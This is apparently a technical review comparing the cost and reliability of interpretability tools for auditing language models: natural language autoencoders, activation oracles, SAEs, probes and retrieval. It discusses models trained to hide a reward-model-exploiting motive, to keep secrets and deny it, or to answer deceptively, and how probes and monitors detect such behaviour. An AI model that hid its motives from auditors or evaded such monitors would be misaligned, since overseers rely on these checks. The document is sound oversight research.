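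If Cammarata is even roughly right, the savings would be considerable. Gemma-3-27B has about 2.7 million neuron sides across its 62 layers. Naming and scoring them all at EleutherAI's prices would cost between \$760 and \$16,000. That is a sixth of the price of doing the same for transcoders with 262,144 features on every layer, and there would be no dictionary to train. The case for explaining neurons instead of transcoder features is stronger for mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise giving a transcoder at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons. For Qwen 3.5 35B, that would mean more than half a million features in each of 40 layers, and they conclude that in practice it is better not to use transcoders on such models.

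However, neurons can't replace dictionaries trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. They show only what each feed-forward step adds to the stream. An auditor who wants to know what information about a user the stream contains by layer 41 would have to reconstruct this from the neurons of all the earlier layers, and would still miss what attention had carried over from other tokens. A residual-stream SAE or an NLA reads the stream directly.

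## Expensive and cheap methods compared on the same tasks

The cost differences described above matter only if the cheaper methods find less. Several experiments test this by giving two or more methods the same task. None gave every method the same compute, so a better result from an expensive explainer doesn't prove that the money was well spent, but a better result from a cheap method is strong evidence in its favor. Some tasks are open-ended, such as finding out why a model behaves oddly. Others concern a property that the researchers chose in advance, and a probe should do best on these.

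### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The most ambitious comparison uses the Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden motive, discussed earlier. Marks and colleagues first trained it on pretraining data that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

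Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate the target model because it had no knowledge of the published paper on this test. Sonnet could prompt the target and, depending on the run, could also use an SAE, an NLA or a search tool for the target's training data. Each run ended with a report, which counted as a success only if it established that the target had knowledge of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. A list of odd habits wasn't enough.

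The percentages in the table come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

| Data the auditor could search | Effect of an NLA | Effect of an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rises from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Everything, from pretraining to reinforcement learning | Success rises | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain, since search alone does well | No reliable gain |

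Auditors with only the pretraining data did better than auditors with all the training data. The documents about the Oxford paper are in the pretraining data, and auditors with nothing else to search often looked for "reward model" and found them almost at once. Auditors with all the data tended to assume that the problem had started in later training, and searched mainly there. The NLA may therefore have helped in the second row partly by making up for a bad search strategy. Telling the auditors to search the pretraining data first might have helped as much at no extra cost. But that would work only if the data contained an incriminating document, and a real model could acquire a motive without one.

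With no data to search, the NLA clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. Repeating the audit is one remedy. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With ten runs, the chance that at least one would reach the right answer is 72 to 80 per cent with an NLA and at most 26 per cent without one. However, whoever ordered the audit would have ten reports and no answer key to show which, if any, were right.

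The SAE revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias itself. Both tools had been trained only on generic text, which handicaps an SAE more than an NLA. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data but failed with one whose training data omitted the synthetic documents. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result to mean that NLA training draws out what the target knows.

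Starting the NLA from a copy of the target model is fair, since an auditor of a real model could do the same. But an activation oracle made from that copy would have had the same head start and needed a fraction of the compute, and the auditor's main tools didn't include one. The experiment therefore can't show that auditors need an NLA rather than an explainer that also shares the target's weights but takes less compute. The comparison with the SAE wasn't matched for compute either, since NLAs take far more to train and run.

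The grading deserves some caution too. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the reports against a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the model's marks agreed with their own on 22 reports. They also added a clause crediting evidence from the target's internals, because the grader from earlier work undervalued it. The clause seems fair, but it may favor NLAs, since they are the tool most likely to produce such evidence.

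The result also depends on the layer, since the NLAs at two-thirds depth missed the motive. Lindsey and colleagues, whose earlier work guided the choice of layer for both the NLA and the SAE, didn't find a feature for reward-model bias at later layers either, so the concept may be absent or faint by then. Perhaps the target's later activations represent the plan to add chocolate but no longer the reason for it. If so, training the later NLA for longer would have wasted money. An auditor can expect the success rate of 12 to 15 per cent once somebody else has found the right layer.

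NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found, as expected, since habits show up in conversation. They did help auditors connect a habit to its cause. In a typical successful run, Sonnet got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, used the NLA to describe the response, and read in the description that this was a known reward-model bias. Mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

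Another auditing benchmark, from March 2026, is less encouraging for expensive tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped its auditing agent, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only the target's input and output text. Models trained on synthetic documents were also easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the bad behaviour. The Haiku model learned about the biases from synthetic documents, so an NLA might do worse on a motive that a model learned some other way.

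### NLA training against PastLens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles starting from NLA verbalizers and from models trained with PastLens, a cheaper method that teaches a model to reproduce between 1 and 50 of the tokens before an activation. They trained several PastLens models for Claude Opus 4.6 on between 16,000 and 3 million sequences, and took verbalizers from four points in NLA training. They then gave all of these models, and a copy of Opus without either kind of earlier training, the same final training on questions and answers.

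PastLens often did as well as the NLA, probably with much less training compute. Its three million sequences average 25.5 tokens, or 77 million tokens in total, and learning to reproduce them takes about $4.6 \times 10^8 N$ operations. The earlier recipe for an NLA, with 128,000 activations and 500-token descriptions, takes sixteen times as many, $7.2 \times 10^9 N$. These estimates leave out prompts and the target model's own computation, and the actual budget for the Opus NLA is unknown. The experiment varied the amount of training for both methods but never matched their compute.

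In a test about hints given to the target, the PastLens models trained on 2 and 3 million sequences wrote out the preceding text instead of answering the question. They had been trained so heavily on that one task that the short question-and-answer training couldn't override it. A team that uses PastLens should probably stop PastLens training early or mix in questions from the start.

Small differences between these oracles' scores mean little, because rewording a question could raise or lower a score by 10 per cent. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When the researchers asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about how users choose memorable brand names. The researchers wrote all the test questions in advance, so the tests don't measure open-ended discovery.

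### Activation oracles against specialised methods

Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with methods built for particular tasks. Three of the tests came from Cywiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to keep secrets and tried five black-box tools and five white-box tools, which read the model's internals, on them. One group of Gemma models hints at a secret word, a second treats the user as male or female but denies doing so, and a Llama model follows hidden instructions encoded in its prompt.

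The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best white-box method. On the hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best white-box method 52 per cent. Both of these white-box methods were based on the logit lens. The best white-box method for the user's gender used an SAE, and the oracle beat it too. The best black-box method was to have the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is". This takes a single generation, but it beat or equalled the oracle in one of the three tests.

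In a fourth test, the target models had been fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and an auditing agent had to work out what had changed. The oracle was given the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. The method it was compared with used the same differences but needed no training. It relied only on Patchscopes and steering, which means adding the difference back into the model and reading the text it generates. The two methods did about equally well. The test left little room for either to do better than the other, because a score of 2 out of 5 already meant identifying the subject of the bad advice, and it is unclear whether there was anything more to find in most of these models.

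The cheaper method in that test is a strong baseline. In the study that introduced it, an agent given its results identified the general purpose of a fine-tune more than twice as often as agents that could only prompt the model, and identified specific details over 30 times as often. The method works partly because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes these traces, so Karvonen and colleagues mixed chat data into the training data for their test models.

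None of the four tests matched the methods' compute. The oracles took 10 to 90 GPU-hours to train, and the logit lens took none. The specialised methods took researchers' time instead. Their pipelines had up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task, and the steering method needed about 100 trial generations to find the right strength. For each oracle, the researchers wrote two questions and used validation prompts to pick the better one. At the prices assumed earlier, the \$36 oracle for Gemma-2-9B pays for itself if it saves a little over an hour of work. That is a good argument for oracles, provided the auditor already knows what to ask, as the researchers did in the secret-keeping tests.

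### Text inversion

In early 2026, another group of researchers tried the released oracles for Qwen3 on a range of safety-relevant tasks and found them hard to use, although the results above had suggested that oracles perform well for the compute needed to train them. About half of the answers the researchers graded were vague or generic. When they asked the oracle for the result of a sum that the target model was about to give, it kept answering 10 or 12, whether the true result was 138 or −8369.

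The deeper problem is text inversion, which Torrielli and colleagues call the usual objection to reading activations in natural language. For example, if the oracle describes the target as uncertain about its modular arithmetic, it may have read the uncertainty from the activation, or it may have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the nearby text and guessed the uncertainty. An auditor usually has the transcript already and doesn't need to pay for an oracle to reconstruct it.

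One control is to have the oracle read activations from identical tokens while changing the text before them. The researchers wrote pairs of problems in which one version left out a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then looked for neutral phrases that appeared in the responses to both versions, like "That means we only need to". If the target model's activations represent that a fact is missing, they should differ between the two versions at these phrases. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. However, the activations may not have represented the missing fact, in which case the oracle could not have detected it from them.

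A similar test edited the target's reasoning. In one example, the target checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity in the original version and by looking at the last digit in the edited one. Both versions continued with "Wait", and the oracle read only the tokens around that word. It detected the change, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it read. Across 15 edited transcripts, every correct update to the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

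A third control is to ask the oracle the same question without giving it any activations. The researchers did this with topics that Qwen3 refuses to discuss honestly, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle's answers included the censored facts when it received the target's activations, but on some prompts it revealed more when it received none. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen3, so it contains the same knowledge as the target, and training it to answer questions had apparently weakened some of the censorship. Without this control, the researchers could easily have credited the activations for what the oracle revealed. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 given only the transcript did about as well as the oracle.

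Text inversion doesn't fully explain the oracle's answers. At about 2,300 points where the target changed course for reasons that weren't obvious from the text, roughly 10 per cent of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. About 5 per cent remained after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer from the preceding text alone. The oracle also detected when they steered the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, before the target's writing visibly changed. These results suggest that the activations contain information beyond the text, but the released oracles rarely extracted it. Several of these tests were small, and all used activations from the middle layer.

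A probe did better than the oracle on a question known in advance. The researchers collected cases in which a user's stated preference made the target change its answer, and asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer. The oracle reached an AUC of 0.60 and the probe 0.77. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe's figure is probably too high, because the researchers tested the probe on its training data.

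### Text inversion in NLAs

The same doubt applies to NLAs, whose loss also rewards repeating the input. To measure how far this could go, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to recover activations from only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. An NLA that reads activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything new, because 12 tokens that the auditor already has can explain most of the variance in an activation.

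Whether researchers learn more from an NLA than from the text depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with three properties of a document that a model might detect but be unable to report: the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They asked Qwen3-8B about each property in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the document. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the document.

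For a model of Qwen's size, it may be cheaper to learn about the text by having a more capable model read it. This won't show what Qwen itself has recognised, and it won't work for the most capable models, because there is no better model to use. The descriptions may also be partly shaped by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the examples for the warm start. The verbalizer could have learned from these examples to remark on old-fashioned phrases, which Qwen doesn't do by itself.

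Questions about what the target would have done in other circumstances seem to be especially hard. Bazzani and Mossing cite a later study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in which methods had to predict whether editing the prompt would change the target's behaviour. NLAs and several other ways of reading activations did no better than a model that saw only the transcript. This may be because the activations contain little about cases that didn't happen, in which case no amount of training would help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all of their training evaluations, which they use only to compare NLAs with each other.

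### Better training for oracles

The unpublished follow-up on Qwen3-8B, mentioned earlier, was meant to fix the vagueness and the false answers. It attributes both problems to training questions about the target's instructions, because an activation may not contain the answer, and an oracle trained on such questions learns to guess. The follow-up instead used questions about what the target would write next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first. The activations came from text the target had written itself, and the oracle received them at twice the usual strength.

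The new oracle was much less vague, but its capabilities improved only marginally. Some of the original oracle's poor results were due to the tests, because Qwen oracles tend to say "No" whatever the question. On one test of whether the target was flattering the user, the original oracle's answers were right only half of the time, but its AUC was 0.83 when scored by how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" or "No". That doesn't fully answer the earlier criticism, since the oracle's 0.60 was already an AUC. The two tests used different setups, and the gap between their results suggests that a single figure for how well an oracle detects flattery is unreliable.

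Giving the oracle more activations also helped. When the question was why the target was about to change course, the original oracle's average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one token to 2.10 with 50. With about 20 tokens, it matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. This is one of the few results in which an oracle beats a text-only reader on an open-ended question, although 2.10 is still a low score.

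False answers are easier to spot if the oracle answers several times. On the secret-word test, 46.6 per cent of single answers were correct. When the oracle answered ten times per case, at least eight answers agreed in 19.4 per cent of cases, and the agreed answer was correct in 94.3 per cent of those. Each case that passes this filter takes about 52 answers, but because the answers are short, this still uses less compute than many NLA descriptions.

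### SAEs against linear probes

An SAE's features are computed from the same activation a probe uses, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. An ordinary probe computes $w \cdot h$ from the activation $h$, while a classifier on the SAE's features $f(h)$ computes $w \cdot f(h)$. The features could still make a property easier to learn from few examples if one of them happens to match it, but the classifier can't use anything the SAE fails to represent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this tradeoff, and *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) cites it for the finding that simple probes can match or beat SAE features on practical tasks.

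Balasubramanian and Feizi add a comparison on ten concepts, such as references to JSON objects in programming. For each concept, they had a language model write 25 sentences that formed minimal pairs, alike except that one expressed the concept and the other didn't. They ran these through Gemma-2-9B and subtracted the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

$$u = \frac{\bar v_+ - \bar v_-}{\lVert \bar v_+ - \bar v_-\rVert}$$

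The score of a text is the largest value of $u \cdot h$ over its tokens. The procedure uses no optimiser and requires only one short pass through the target. The SAE feature in the comparison came from Gemma Scope, and the oracle came from Karvonen and colleagues. The hard negatives in the table are texts on the same subject that avoid the concept, such as code that handles data without mentioning JSON.

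| Method | AUC, all negatives | AUC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The method that used the least compute performed best, so adjusting for compute could not change which method came first. The oracle's drop on hard negatives suggests that it relied partly on the general subject of the text, but the figures in the second column are rough because the ten concepts had only 48 hard negatives in total.

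The SAE's low score may partly reflect inaccurate feature labels. The benchmark defines each concept by the automatic label of an SAE feature and then tests that same feature. If the label is inaccurate, the feature will fail to detect what the label describes, however well it detects something else. A direction built from examples of the label doesn't have this problem. The test is realistic for an auditor who picks features by name, because the same mismatch would mislead the auditor too. It is a weaker measure of the SAE's value for discovery, where there is no label to start from.

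Two comparisons found no clear advantage for more expensive explainers over linear probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that linear probes classified activations better than Chalnev's NLA-like system did. In the work on the improved oracle recipe, oracles trained on narrow tasks fairly consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. There is little sign that a trained explainer adds anything when the question is known and there are enough labelled examples.

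### Retrieval without a trained explainer

Linear probes don't need a trained explainer, but somebody has to name the concept first. Balasubramanian and Feizi propose a method for open-ended questions that also works without a trained explainer. Their system, HARP, consists of a database and a language-model agent, GPT-4o mini. The database holds 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents and stores each activation with the text around its token. The agent receives a new activation without its text.

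1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the new one and reads the passages they came from.
2. It looks for a theme, such as music, and averages the matching activations into a direction $u$.
3. It removes that direction from the activation $a$, which leaves $a' = a - (u \cdot a)\,u$.
4. It searches again with $a'$. If the theme has gone from the results, the agent accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

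To test open-ended discovery, the researchers averaged the activations over each passage, either a summary of a bill before the US Congress or a Wikipedia paragraph, and asked each method for five main concepts. HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the passages' content as the trained methods. On bills, 24 per cent of the oracle's concepts duplicated earlier ones, and on Wikipedia 31 per cent did.

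This win is less convincing than the one with minimal pairs. HARP did badly on the bills at first because its database contained hardly any legal text, so the researchers added some. They present this as a strength, and adding documents is easier than retraining an SAE. But they made the change after seeing the problem, and made no similar adjustment for the trained methods. The averaged activation also suits a method built on averages better than it suits an oracle trained on runs of individual tokens. Since the goal was to summarise a passage, reading it would have taken less work than using any of these methods.

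Recovering secrets from fine-tuned models is a fairer test, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

To find the secret word, HARP ran a single search and identified the dominant theme of the results. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that most of the oracle's advantage on this task is a kind of retrieval. They describe SAEs and oracles as lossy databases that compress their training data into weights and can't be extended without retraining.

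The oracle's 80 per cent is far above the 21 per cent that Karvonen and colleagues reported for a Gemma-2-9B oracle on a secret-word test. Balasubramanian and Feizi used prompts that asked for a hint, gave the oracle an activation from the start of the assistant's turn instead of the full prompt, and accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame". The SAE's score rose by a larger factor, from at most 4 per cent to 51. These differences in test setup evidently matter more than the choice of method, so scores from different papers shouldn't be compared directly.

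HARP needs no training, but it does require running 26 million tokens through Gemma-2-9B. This takes about $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or a little over an hour on an H100 at a tenth of its rated speed, and the activations fill about 190 gigabytes. The oracle for the same model took 12 hours to train, so HARP saves roughly \$32 at \$3 per GPU-hour. Each question then costs more with HARP, because the agent may search and reason many times before it answers. If that adds one cent per question, the saving is gone after 3,200 questions. The saving would be far greater compared with an NLA, but the study didn't include one.

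It is therefore too early to extend to NLAs the researchers' conclusion that trained methods don't yet find more than retrieval would. HARP's tools can't express a concept that the target model encodes nonlinearly or computes over several layers, and HARP can find only what its documents mention. A database of generic text would contain the word "flame" many times but not the invented Oxford paper, which the NLA sometimes named after training only on generic text. Running HARP on the Haiku model would be an inexpensive way to find out how much these limits matter.

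## Whether the explanations are true, and the cost of checking them

The prices so far cover producing an explanation but not checking whether it is right. The cost of checking is easy to overlook with an NLA because the output is so readable. Anthropic introduced NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself", unlike SAEs, whose output trained researchers have to interpret. But a false claim in fluent English looks just like a true one. An auditor who has to work out what a numbered feature means will probably notice when the evidence is thin, while one who reads that the model is hiding something may not.

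### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text resembling pretraining data and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check each claim about that text. The text supported roughly two-thirds of the claims about its theme, but only about a quarter of those about names or specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

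The researchers used the AV to describe the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence requires ten descriptions instead of one, which still takes little compute. But recurrence is weak evidence, because neighbouring activations contain information about much of the same text and the same AV describes them all, so a mistake the AV tends to make can recur too.

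The AR provides another weak check. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. The difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

The NLAs released for open models appear to be less reliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the text before the activation. They also measured how useful the descriptions were by having the model answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

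| Target | Questions answered correctly | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be informative even when most of its details are unsupported. For example, one source text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The NLA for Qwen correctly described the text as giving someone's real name, but supplied three different wrong names.

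The last column probably overstates how many claims are false. It measures whether the text supports a claim, so a correct claim about a word the model is planning to write could count as unsupported.

### Whether more training makes them more reliable

The rate of verifiably false claims in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat throughout training, although longer training should gradually remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with the same recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and the open model Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose.

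The two results may differ because of the target models, or because Lek and colleagues counted unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones. Neither result justifies training for more steps to reduce errors. By the earlier extrapolation, even raising the Gemma-3-27B NLA's FVE to 0.80 would take three to seven times the original compute. An auditor would still have to check the descriptions afterwards, though they might well contain more information. In the retrained NLAs, descriptions became better at distinguishing a text from a close variant, for example "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book".

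Changing the reward seems more promising. Bazzani and Mossing trained the NLA for 50 extra steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims. This substantially improved the accuracy of its claims about the text, but the NLA also became somewhat worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

Rewarding accuracy throughout training instead made the descriptions vague. One test text was a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university, which is more accurate but not much help to an investigator.

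The grader's instructions also excluded claims about the model's inner state from the score, because a reader of the text can't check them. This training may therefore leave an NLA just as unreliable about the model's reasoning, which is what an auditor most wants to know about.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction loss. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach from a description $z$ is

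$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-u\rVert^2\mid z\right]=2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $u$ is the reconstructor's guess and $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that produce this description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2. The AV earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

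Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the AV when its description helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify it as "right". On the three retrained models, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84 per cent to 61–73 per cent, with similar scores for usefulness. Lek and colleagues caution that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole gain to the new reward.

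### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction score wouldn't establish that an explanation is true. Successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

Their example is a description with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The AR may need only the first claim to reconstruct the vector. If someone replaces the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the new words move the reconstructed vector, so a false explanation that leaves the vector in the same place scores just as well.

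They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the AR responds to how close a claim is to the text rather than whether it is true. The experiment covered only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares a true account of an activation with eight rivals in each of 40 conversations. When the rivals were accounts of other activations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, it won only 56 to 64 per cent, where 50 is chance. The explanations clearly contained plenty of information about each conversation, but little that could reveal a false claim in a fluent account.

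*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also examines what the reconstruction score can show about individual claims, since users treat it as their main test of an explanation. Activations from the same layer can be similar even when their texts have nothing in common, so the paper measures a chance level by comparing reconstructions with activations from other texts. This comparison takes little compute.

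The most striking support for Šekrst and Geld comes from an informal robustness study by another group. The group trained several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, Claude worked a love of ancient Carthage into every description, and reinforcement learning removed almost all of it. In another, Claude deliberately wrote false statements about the text. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normally trained one, although almost all its claims were false. The normal NLA's claims also became less accurate during reinforcement learning.

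One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and the part of the description about the last token matters most for reconstruction. The study used one small model and less training data than Anthropic's run, and a larger NLA might depend less on its warm start. Still, the study shows that an NLA can reach a good FVE with descriptions that are almost entirely wrong.

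The descriptions can still be useful. For the earlier rhyming couplet, the NLA's description included "rabbit" before the target had written the word, so the AV can't have copied it from the text. But the first line contains "carrot" and "grab it", and an AV that recovered those words could have guessed the rhyme itself. The researchers had to intervene to find out whether the target was planning the rhyme.

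### Changing a rhyme by editing its explanation

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description at the line break, they also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered the target's activation $h$ at that one token only:

$$h' = h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

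The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. When it was high enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. So a failed intervention doesn't refute an explanation. The auditor may have the right idea but be intervening at the wrong layer, and checking this could require training another NLA on a different layer.

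Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words affect the model but deny that this validates the reconstruction score. They argue that "mouse" selects a different region of activation space, and that only the change in the target's behaviour shows what that region does. This seems right, since the experiment supports the explanation by going beyond reconstruction. Some doubt remains about whether the model had been planning a rhyme, because a vector that represents "mouse" might make the word more likely either way.

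A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, without adding anything about odd numbers. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. They concluded that the NLA had captured a belief that influences the model's choice.

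Šekrst and Geld suggest, more cautiously, that the vector may simply act like an extra instruction that penalises even numbers. In that case, the result shows that some state affects the answer, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Small changes to the prompt also affected how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

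### The same scrutiny for probes and SAE labels

Methods that take little compute also need interventions if an auditor wants to know why a model did something. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The probe reached an AUC of 0.98 even though the model had instructions to answer deceptively.

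To test how much the model's answers depended on what the probe reads, researchers removed the probe's direction from the activation. They also used an SAE with 16,384 features to break the activation into parts, and removed different groups of 16 features.

| Removed from the activation | "True" or "False" answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score, counting how active they are | 17.6% |
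| 16 features that rank high for both the probe and the model's output | 12.1% |
| 16 features whose directions best match the probe's | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's direction changed some answers, but fewer than a fifth, even though the probe's AUC was nearly perfect. The features that looked most relevant from the probe's weights alone had little influence, partly because a feature can match the probe's direction without being active. An auditor who used those weights to explain the deception would mostly name features that have little effect on it.

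Removing the 16 shared features didn't make the model honest either. Nearly all of the flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. These results come from one layer of one model and rely on an SAE that loses some of the activation. Other layers may also carry the same information, so the 18 per cent could understate how much the model depends on truth.

This matters less for an alarm, because a monitor can use a property that merely accompanies deception as long as the two keep occurring together. Tiwari and colleagues cite research in which very accurate probes had learned the format of a task instead of the intended property. A test set that shares the training data's format wouldn't reveal this mistake, so the auditor needs labelled examples from another source.

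An SAE label can be wrong in a similar way. Tiwari and colleagues cite a study by Ma and colleagues, who found that features selected for their association with reasoning often responded to words that accompany it. A feature labelled "reasoning" might detect the word "therefore". An auditor can test this with passages that contain the word but no reasoning, and with passages that contain reasoning but not the word. To find out whether the model uses the feature, the auditor has to remove or change it.

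### What the checks cost

A probe always makes the same claim, so one set of new labels gives an error rate for every later use on similar text. An NLA makes new claims in every description, so the checking has to continue for as long as it is used. An auditor can use a general error rate to decide how suspicious to be, but not to identify which claims are false.

The estimates below use the earlier prices for chips and people's time, an explainer of Gemma-3-27B's size and 30 seconds for each label or claim. They also assume that a description contains ten claims and that a researcher needs an hour to design and interpret an intervention.

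| What the auditor checks | Work needed | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe's accuracy | 200 new labels | \$50 | Once per property, and again if the text or target changes |
| An SAE feature's label | 100 test passages | \$25 | Once per feature used |
| An oracle's answer | Ten answers with the activations and ten without | Under 1 cent | Every question |
| An NLA's claims about the text | A person compares ten claims with the transcript | \$2.50 | Every description |
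| An NLA's claim about the model's reasoning | Edited descriptions, steering and an hour of a researcher's time | \$30 | Every claim |

The oracle's check takes little compute because it tests only whether the answers are consistent and depend on the activations. It therefore can't confirm that they are true. Explaining a probe's or a feature's role in behaviour would also require an intervention, with a compute requirement similar to that in the last row.

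The main expense in that \$30 is deciding what the model should do differently if the claim is true. Compute accounts for very little of it. The reward experiment averaged five edited descriptions into one vector and repeated this ten times. On a Gemma-sized NLA, the 50 descriptions and 100 reconstructions would cost about 7 cents.

Šekrst and Geld propose a way to save some of that work. The auditor edits the clause in question and runs both versions of the explanation through the AR. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the clause, so the auditor marks it as unverified and stops. If it does change, the auditor can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model. The first step is easy to automate and would at least separate the claims worth an hour of checking from those that don't affect the reconstruction.

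Repeated samples are cheap too, but they need a baseline. To test whether Qwen3-8B represents that it has made up a fact, Bazzani and Mossing generate 48 descriptions for each case. In transcripts without an invention, about 1 per cent of descriptions wrongly suggest one. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 48 descriptions would be

$$1-0.99^{48}\approx 38\%$$

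A single alarming sentence among dozens is therefore weak evidence. The auditor has to compare how often the claim appears with how often it appears in descriptions of ordinary transcripts, and generating those descriptions adds to the cost.

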